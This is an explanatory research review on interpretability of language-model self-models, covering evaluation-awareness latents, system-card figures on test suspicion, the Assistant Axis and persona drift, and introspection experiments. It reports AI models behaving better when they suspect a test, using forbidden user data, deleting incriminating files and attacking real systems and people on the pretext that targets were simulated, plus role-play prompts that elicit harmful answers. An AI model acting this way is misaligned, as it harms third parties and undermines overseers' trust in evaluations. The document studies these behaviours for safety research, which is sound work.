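The result for "fake or suspicious content" has another possible explanation. The honeypots are full of fraud and concealment, and a latent that promotes the word "fraud" may help Claude notice that an action is dishonest. Suppressing it would then make Claude less likely to notice wrongdoing, without changing its beliefs about being tested. Anthropic considers a related possibility, that the directions mix evaluation awareness with ethics. It thinks this is less likely because neither the prompt pairs nor the latents' example texts concern good or bad behaviour.

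One transcript also counts against the explanation. An auditing model had asked Claude to train a content filter and marked some real user data as off limits. Claude normally left the data alone, but with the latent suppressed it used the data while writing that this violated the policy. It had evidently noticed the violation, though one transcript can't show that this is typical.

That transcript comes from a second experiment, in which the auditing model ran 50 scenarios over many turns. Two directions, the "fake or suspicious content" latent and the contrast between a fictional and a real scenario, increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. The strongest effects were well outside the range for random latents. Claude mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, and did not pursue harmful aims of its own. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test makes the model's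 ethical principles more salient. The researchers found no latents for deception or secrecy among those that grew during training, but they say their search could easily have missed some.

Probably only a minority of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended on suspecting a test. Even under the most effective suppression, the final model did no worse than Claude Sonnet 4. The early snapshot was more sensitive, and suppressing some directions raised its misbehaviour on the honeypots above Sonnet 4's rate, so later training must also have improved the model in ways that don't depend on this suspicion. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, adds that the model improved on tests it could not have told apart from ordinary use.

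Suppression shows what effect the latents can have on behaviour, and the researchers also wanted to know what effect they have without intervention. They took ten responses to each honeypot from the early snapshot, 1,000 in all, and used the four latents to predict whether Claude would behave well or badly in each. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the predictions were only slightly better than chance, and they were worse still when the latents were measured on the prompt alone. The latents therefore account for at most a small part of the variation in Claude's behaviour from one response to the next.

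### A test, or text that looks artificial?

None of the four labels mentions a test. The example texts come from a public dataset, where the "fake or suspicious content" latent fires on fabrications in which nobody is testing Claude. Each latent on its own therefore appears to represent a property of the text. Claude may still use these latents as evidence that a scenario is a test, with the fakery latent activating a representation of being tested in later layers. That would explain why suppressing the latent reduces mentions of a test. An attribution graph for a honeypot prompt could show whether this link exists. Anthropic doesn't yet understand the mechanism, so it names circuit methods as a next step.

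To separate the two meanings, a researcher needs artificial text without a test and a test without artificial text.

| Prompt | If the latent means "this text looks artificial" | If it means "I am being tested" |
|---|---|---|
| A honeypot with invented companies and emails | Fires | Fires |
| A real customer's half-finished website, full of placeholder text | Fires | Silent |
| A genuine past request, repeated with a notice that the reply will be graded | Silent | Fires |
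| A honeypot written for another company's model, which Claude only has to summarise | Fires | Silent |

The last row matters most for a self-model because its text describes a test, but not one of Claude. The notice in the third row needs the control described earlier for marking schemes, which places the same words in a story. If the latent reached 6 on the honeypot, 5 on the website and 0.3 on the graded request, it would be a latent for artificial text, even if it strongly influenced Claude's behaviour in tests.

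The direction from the prompt pair about testing is closer to the right content, but the prompts also differ in whether they contain words such as "testing" and "simulated". In a honeypot where Claude could delete incriminating files, it normally refused without mentioning a test. When researchers suppressed this direction, Claude deleted the files, so unspoken suspicion of a test may have contributed to the refusal. Anthropic says the intervention may instead have just impaired the model's reasoning, because Claude deleted the files without discussing them, which is unusual when it misbehaves unprompted.

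Accidents in 2026 showed that the two ideas can differ in practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. In a separate case in July, Claude Mythos 5, from Anthropic's most capable line of models, attempted an attack on real people during a UK AISI test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too.

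All these cases were tests that involved real people. A latent for being tested would have been correct if it fired, while a latent for fictional people would have been incorrect, so transcripts like these would help distinguish the two. They also provide a case where the supposed representation is mistaken, which the literature on causal abstraction requires and Yetman's conditions omit.

### The system cards of 2026

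Later audits also examined the model's internals, but not always with the same tools. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic trained an SAE at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the system card, the researchers used gradients to find the latents that causally affected a response. This addresses the problem Guo and colleagues raise, that the inputs that activate a latent don't determine its effect. The summary's examples include "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", which concern misconduct more than the model's belief that it is being tested.

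The published figures measure several different things, so they don't form a single trend.

| Model | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Responses to honeypots that mention a test | Over 80% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Audit transcripts in which the model privately considers whether it is in a test | About 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Audit transcripts in which internal signs of suspicion connect to a choice | 32% |
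| Claude Mythos 5.1 | The same | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same | 43% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, before release | UK AISI cases in which the model considers that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |

The figure for Mythos Preview comes from *Overview*, part of the same outside summary. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes the next four figures from Anthropic's November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2. An investigating model with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judging model scores it from 1 to 10. A score from 2 to 5 means that the evidence is weak or that the audited model's suspicion of being tested is unconnected to anything it does. The published share counts only transcripts that score 6 or more, where the suspicion is connected to a concrete choice.

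The 43 per cent therefore combines how often the model suspects a test with how often the suspicion matters. If 43 of 100 transcripts score 6 or more, the model might have suspected a test in 50 of the 100, or in 95. cheema objects that this leaves the prevalence unclear, and that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether suspicion makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. The suppression experiments on Sonnet 4.5 did give such an estimate, so the newer card is less informative on this point than the one from 2025. The scores also needn't come from dictionary latents, and a judging model's rating that suspicion "shaped" a choice is weaker evidence than changing the suspicion and observing that the choice changes.

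The 96 per cent figure comes from UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). It doesn't contradict the 43 per cent figure, because UK AISI used its own tests and because considering that one might be in a test is a lower bar than acting on it. How well the model can tell tests from ordinary use depends on how often it also considers this possibility in ordinary use. If it did so in 10 per cent of real conversations, the thought would be 9.6 times as common in tests and would be good evidence of being in one. At 80 per cent, the thought would be only 1.2 times as common in tests, and the model would merely be suspicious in general.

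Anthropic reports something closer to this comparison for Claude Sonnet 5, another 2026 model, whose internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use. Sonnet 5 also mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, but this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, examined whether models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found that a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test unprompted less often than the older Sonnet 4.5 did.

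Outsiders can't repeat the latent comparisons on Claude, but they could try something similar on open models. For example, they could run a set of honeypots through the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 and look for latents like "fake or suspicious content". Steering deception and testing latents in Llama 3.3 70B gave mixed results, so the findings for Sonnet 4.5 may not carry over to other models or other kinds of test.

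### Written suspicion and internal signals

In Sonnet 4.5, the activity of the latents broadly matched the model's written suspicion of being tested. Both increased over training, and suppressing the latents reduced the written suspicion. The match was weaker for single responses, where the four latents only modestly separated those that mentioned a test from those that didn't. That comparison used the whole transcript, so the latents could have been responding to Claude's own words about a test.

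A second method suggested that some suspicion stays just below the surface. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and Anthropic exaggerated the difference between a newer model's scores and an older one's:

$$\ell_{amplified} = \ell_{new} + \alpha\,(\ell_{new} - \ell_{old})$$

Suppose a reply can begin in two ways, one of which calls the scenario a test. The old model scores that opening 1 and the new model scores it 2, while both score the ordinary opening 3. The probability of mentioning a test is then about 12 per cent in the old model and 27 per cent in the new one. With α = 1, the amplified score for the test opening is 3, and its probability rises to 50 per cent.

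When the researchers amplified the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned a test more often and earlier. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 did not mention a test, but the amplified version said the scenario appeared designed to pressure it. The information may already have been present in Sonnet 4.5, as Anthropic suggests. But amplification would also exaggerate a general habit of calling things tests, whether or not the model had recognised this one.

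The two kinds of evidence disagreed in both directions in 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the June system card for Mythos 5, reports that suspicion of being tested and reasoning about being graded are both significant and not always written down, so a count of written remarks is too low. For Mythos Preview, such a count could instead overstate the change. Its written remarks about tests were about 30 per cent more common than those of Claude Opus 4.6, but according to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the outside summary cited earlier, Anthropic attributes this mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them. The model's reasoning about tests had changed much less.

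Written suspicion can also be an unreliable guide to what the model believes. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even when, asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Its claim that the targets were simulated may have been a justification for going ahead, or the model may have represented the situation differently during the task than when answering the question. Reading the same latents at both moments would help to decide between these explanations. If a latent for fictional people were active during the attack but not during the question, the model's representation of the situation would have changed. If the latent were inactive both times, the written reason would probably be a pretext.

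## What methods without dictionaries find about the assistant persona

Most of the evidence so far depends on dictionaries, which can miss a latent for the assistant persona, split it into several or give it a misleading label. A researcher who already knows which concept to look for doesn't need a dictionary. The usual method is to average the model's activations over texts with the concept, then subtract the average over texts without it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied this method to the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B. They found a direction that separates each model's usual character from the others it can play, and this direction already has a related meaning in base models.

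### Where the Assistant sits among 275 characters

Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to list 275 roles, including editor, gamer, oracle and hive, with five system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) for each. They combined each prompt with 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model judged how fully each answer took on the role. The researchers discarded answers that failed to do so and averaged the middle-layer activations over the rest to get a vector for each role. Because every role answered the same questions, comparing roles largely cancels out the effect of the questions' topics.

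The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first component runs from characters such as bards, ghosts and leviathans to reviewers, evaluators and consultants. The roles have similar positions along it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The model's ordinary answers fell close to the consultants' end, at a distance of only 3 per cent of the range. On the next nine components, the ordinary answers were well inside the range.

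The Assistant Axis itself is a simple difference:

$$v = \bar{a} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} a_r$$

Here ā is the average activation when the model answers as itself, and the a_r are the vectors for the R roles it played fully. At the middle layer, this direction has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component.

The axis is built from the difference between ordinary and role-played answers, so its value falls when the model plays somebody else, as expected of a persona latent. But that difference also includes anything else that distinguishes the two kinds of answer, such as tone, vocabulary and layout. A low value could mean that the model is speaking as a pirate, or only that its prose is more colourful. Steering helps tell these apart, because a direction for style alone shouldn't change who the model says it is.

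### Pushing a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues gave the models roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer or debugger, and steered them at every token. Without steering, a model usually plays such a role while still calling itself an AI. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it named Alibaba. Steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering in that direction made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

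This resembles the experiment in which Claude 3 Sonnet called itself a person when Templeton and colleagues suppressed a single latent. The evidence here is much broader, with 50 roles, several questions about identity and three models, and it doesn't rely on a dictionary. When pushed away from the Assistant, Qwen mostly took on human characters, Llama divided its answers evenly between human and nonhuman characters, and Gemma mostly took on nonhuman ones, often with names that suggested software. This casts doubt on the idea that models simply default to being human.

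The axis also affects behaviour. The researchers tested the three models on 1,100 prompts that tell a model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. The models gave harmful answers to between 65 and 89 per cent of these prompts, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent when the request came without the character. Steering towards the Assistant reduced harmful answers significantly. The models mostly still engaged with the question but redirected it towards something harmless, so the effect was not just a rise in refusals.

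### Which conversations cause drift

To see how the persona changes during longer conversations, Lu and colleagues had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play users. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code or writing. They drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, whichever model played the user.

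The content of the user's latest message predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model therefore seems to respond mostly to the latest message, with less momentum than the word "drift" implies, and a conversation drifts because the user's messages become more emotional or more insistent.

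Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the Assistant, while demands to describe its experience or stop hedging about its own nature moved it away. The questions that activate Gemma's latent 2138 are of the second kind, so a high value on that latent may accompany a weaker assistant persona. One could test this by measuring both in the same model.

The result also suggests another explanation for the trope latents of Claude 3 Sonnet. In Llama, at least, ghosts lie at the opposite end of the axis from the Assistant. Asking Claude what it is like to be Claude may have moved the model away from its usual persona and so activated latents for ghosts and souls. If so, those latents are weak evidence about what that persona contains.

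Moving away from the Assistant makes harmful behaviour more likely but does not determine it. In Qwen and the other models, a first reply's distance from the Assistant end of the axis correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful answers on the next turn. The axis measures this distance but does not identify which character the model has adopted. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

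### Limiting the drift

Lu and colleagues tried to prevent harmful drift with what they call activation capping. If an activation h falls below a threshold τ along the axis, they raise it to the threshold:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min\left(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0\right)$$

Here v has length 1 and ⟨h, v⟩ is the amount of h that lies along it. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), h = (1, 2) and τ = 3. The activation has 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 units along the axis, so capping adds 0.8v to bring it to 3, giving (1.48, 2.64). An activation that already has 3 or more is unchanged. Capping therefore disturbs ordinary replies less than constant steering would.

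The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the values in their collection of ordinary and role-played answers, and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This reduced harmful answers to the role-play prompts by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. A starting rate of 80 per cent, for example, would fall to about 32 per cent. They chose the threshold and layers using results from these same tests, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic.

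In one simulated conversation, an increasingly isolated user told Llama that they wanted to leave the world behind, and Llama endorsed the idea. With capping, it treated the messages as signs of serious distress. The persona direction therefore affects the model's behaviour in practice, though this doesn't require the model to represent that it has left its usual role.

### The same axis before chat training

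Two experiments tested whether chat training creates the axis. In the first, the base version of Gemma 2 27B processed role-played answers written by the chat version. The main components of its activations were nearly identical to the chat model's. This shows that the base model already organises characters in a similar way, although some similarity is expected because both models processed the same texts, in which a bard's answers differ from a reviewer's.

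In a second, more informative experiment, Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions. The base models continued openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as" 400 times for each opening and steering strength. When steered towards the Assistant, they more often described supportive professionals, such as therapists, consultants and coaches, and traits such as friendly, kind and helpful. They mentioned spiritual and religious purposes less often.

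Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly inherits from helpful human characters and acquires further associations, such as being an AI, during chat training. The base models' completions suggest that the axis already had a coherent meaning before chat training, which it should not have had if chat training had built the persona from nothing. But the base models did not start describing themselves as chatbots, as they should have if chat training had only picked out a ready-made AI character.

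The openings make the second half of that conclusion less certain. People write most sentences that begin "My job is to", so a base model is unlikely to continue one in a machine's voice, even if the axis already has some connection with AI. Repeating the experiment with "I am a computer program, and my job is to" would show whether steering then favours a helpful chatbot over a rogue computer.

Even so, this is the clearest evidence that chat training selects much of the assistant persona. It also explains why dictionary comparisons find so few new latents. A chat model can get a new default character by starting every reply near one end of an existing direction, and a crosscoder doesn't have to learn a new latent for that.

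### The case for persona selection, and its limits

Marks and colleagues treat the axis as direct evidence for their persona selection account, in which the language model writes a character and later training refines it. They also cite emergent misalignment, where training on insecure code makes a model harmful in general. On their account, this training shifts the character toward the kind of person who would write such code unprompted, plausibly a malicious one. If the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, the same code no longer implies malice, and the broad effect disappears. An explanation based only on the code the model learned to write would not predict that difference.

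Some mistakes that models make when describing themselves also fit the account. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running vending machines, told a customer it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Developers had little reason to train models to say these things, but a model that builds its assistant out of human characters could easily say them.

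A coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues is harder to explain. They wrote a user message in which a coin flip decides whether Claude is asked to solve an ordinary probability problem (heads) or help poison a city's water (tails). The message stops just before the result. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over many versions of the experiment, its base model typically gave the two about equal probability. The assistant's preferences therefore influence text that the assistant isn't supposed to be writing.

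One explanation is that the language model has acquired preferences of its own and the Assistant is a mask. Another is that the Assistant's traits have spread to every character the model writes. Marks and colleagues don't think there is enough evidence yet to choose between such views. Either explanation complicates the search for persona latents, because a latent that fires during the user's turn could still belong to the assistant persona.

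They also describe a case that persona latents might miss. Suppose a model can write as Alice, who knows about the 2024 Olympics, or as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Training the model to deny knowing about those Olympics might teach it to switch to Bob whenever they come up. Bob's denial would be sincere, so a latent for deception might not activate even though the system as a whole conceals information. In the discussion under the forum version of Marks and colleagues' essay, a reader similarly separates the part of a model that simulates authors from the circuitry that decides which author to simulate. The characters could all come from the base model, while chat training built the circuitry that chooses among them.

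A more basic objection is that people learn who they are partly from their own past conduct, not only by choosing from a fixed stock of characters, and an AI system might come to do the same. Marks and colleagues acknowledge it is unclear whether chat-only latents extend the persona or come from something learned from scratch. They expect that much larger amounts of later training could make selection a less complete explanation.

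### Reporting a planted concept

In all these experiments, researchers find the direction and interpret it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Jack Lindsey, Anthropic, October 2025) tests whether a model can report on its own activations. Lindsey added the direction for a known concept, such as "oceans", to Claude's activations and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Nothing in the conversation mentioned the concept.

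Steering a model towards oceans makes it talk about oceans, much as Claude once talked about the Golden Gate Bridge, so naming the injected concept isn't enough to show introspection. Stronger evidence is the model saying that it notices something unusual, provided it says this before mentioning the sea and doesn't say it when nothing has been injected. *Introspection or entropy?* reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and correctly named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength.

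Suppose a model detects 20 per cent of injections and never gives a false alarm. In 100 trials, half of them with an injection, it reports an injection 10 times and is right each time. It reports no injection in the other 90 trials, but 40 of those had one, so its negative reports are nearly worthless as evidence. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and dependent on context.

The study also tested whether models can tell a planted thought from text they have read, recognise words in their own reply that they hadn't intended, and control their internal states on request. The second test comes closest to self-knowledge, because the model has to compare the words in its reply with what it had been about to write.

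Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment in large open models. The models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably identify the injected concept, and they tended to guess common, concrete things such as apples. A general ability to detect unusual activity would explain this better than an ability to read their own thoughts.

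*Introspection or entropy?* also re-examines the effect in open models, and its title suggests an even simpler possibility. An injection may just make the model less certain of every answer. If the model normally says "no" almost every time, any such disturbance would make it say "yes" more often. Researchers can check this by injecting the same directions and asking a question whose answer is obviously no, such as whether stones can swim. If the model says "yes" more often there too, it isn't detecting anything.

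*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found no false alarms across a variety of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model answered as its trained assistant persona, so the ability seems to come mostly from chat training. This complicates the account from the Assistant Axis, because the base model may supply much of the character while later training may make the model better at reporting on its activations, or more likely to do so. Developers can also train models directly to make such reports. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters learned to report planted concepts, including one absent from its training.

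Reporting an internal state is separate from having a latent about AI. If training rewarded a model for saying it is an AI, the model can activate such a latent and answer correctly whenever someone asks what it is, without any access to whether the latent is active. A model also doesn't need a concept of AI to detect that the concept "ocean" has been planted in its activations.

When Qwen was told to be a debugger and steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. Its persona had changed, but it didn't say that anything was wrong. An experiment could steer a model along the axis and first ask it whether its sense of who is speaking has changed. Accurate answers would be much stronger evidence than a false biography that the persona direction is connected to a self-model.

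### Neurons in place of latents

Latents and the Assistant Axis are directions that researchers construct, whereas the neurons in a model's MLPs are part of the model itself. For each token, a neuron computes a number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. Like a latent, a neuron therefore has a strength (the number) and a direction (the vector). Researchers turned to dictionaries largely because individual neurons seemed to fire on unrelated things.

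In October 2026, Cammarata, of Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread much of the evidence about what neurons do. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90 per cent of poles have one main job and roughly another 7 per cent have two related jobs. Many neurons that appear to mix unrelated jobs make sense given their history. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

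The percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, includes two critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. Neurons can have clear functions even if researchers understand very little of the whole model, since knowing what each neuron does isn't enough to know how millions of them work together.

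Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, reached a related result by looking at what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B fires on two subjects that seem unrelated, the Gospel writer John and John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. In both cases the neuron adds "John", a word missing from its automatic description.

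Persona latents could be mislabelled in the same way. One Claude latent has the label "Dialogue speakers / assistants", which covers the varied texts that activate it. Its effect on the model's next words might be simpler, and measuring that effect would also show whether the latent has anything to do with being an AI.

Neurons would also make base and chat models easier to compare. Unlike a latent, a neuron keeps its place in the network during further training, so researchers can match neurons across the two models by position. If a neuron fires on more tokens in the chat model but adds nearly the same vector in both, chat training has extended an existing function. A crosscoder can wrongly represent this change as a new latent.

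Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared fine-tuned models with their base versions and found that training reused the functions of existing neurons. They studied models trained to have particular flaws, such as hidden triggers or emergent misalignment, so the result supports persona selection only by analogy. In other tests, neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

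Whether neurons can replace dictionaries for a whole computation depends on how many neurons the model needs at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs for tracing circuits. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, kept only the 320 strongest of 4,096 neurons in the parts of a Qwen model that processed each token. This raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9 per cent.

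*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9 per cent of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5 per cent, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token.

A persona may well be spread over many neurons. If a thousand neurons each add 0.01 units along the Assistant Axis, together they move the model by 10 units. Each neuron might have a clear function, such as producing polite openings or numbered steps, but none would represent the assistant persona by itself.

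### Translating activations into text

Another method describes a whole activation in words instead of listing its parts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the activation. During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model treated a situation as an evaluation without saying so. The researchers checked such findings with other methods.

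A sentence can express relations between concepts that separate latents leave out. For example, a dictionary might show that latents for "AI", "fiction" and "first person" are all active both when a model is writing a robot's monologue and when it has concluded that its own situation is staged. A description could distinguish the two cases, which is a considerable advantage for studying self-models.

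The training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. The copy that writes the text is itself a language model and may fill gaps with what usually happens in stories about AI. A claim such as "the assistant suspects a test" therefore needs a separate check, which can be done with the second copy, the one that rebuilds the activation from the text. Suppose the error is 0.20 with the full description. If it rises to 0.35 when a researcher deletes that sentence, the sentence carries information about the activation. If it stays at 0.20, the sentence may add nothing. Replacing "the assistant" with "the user" would show whether the activation contains who suspects the test, or only that somebody does.

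Tools of this kind have become more important as laboratories have stopped waiting for complete explanations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that Anthropic's team had moved from decomposing whole networks towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. The reasons include real cases of misbehaviour that need investigating and models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

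The change makes a long catalogue of persona latents less useful and a measurement that works on a particular conversation more useful. The Assistant Axis already provides such a measurement. It can show that Qwen has moved away from its usual character while a conversation with a troubled user is still going on, even if nobody has listed the latents or neurons responsible.
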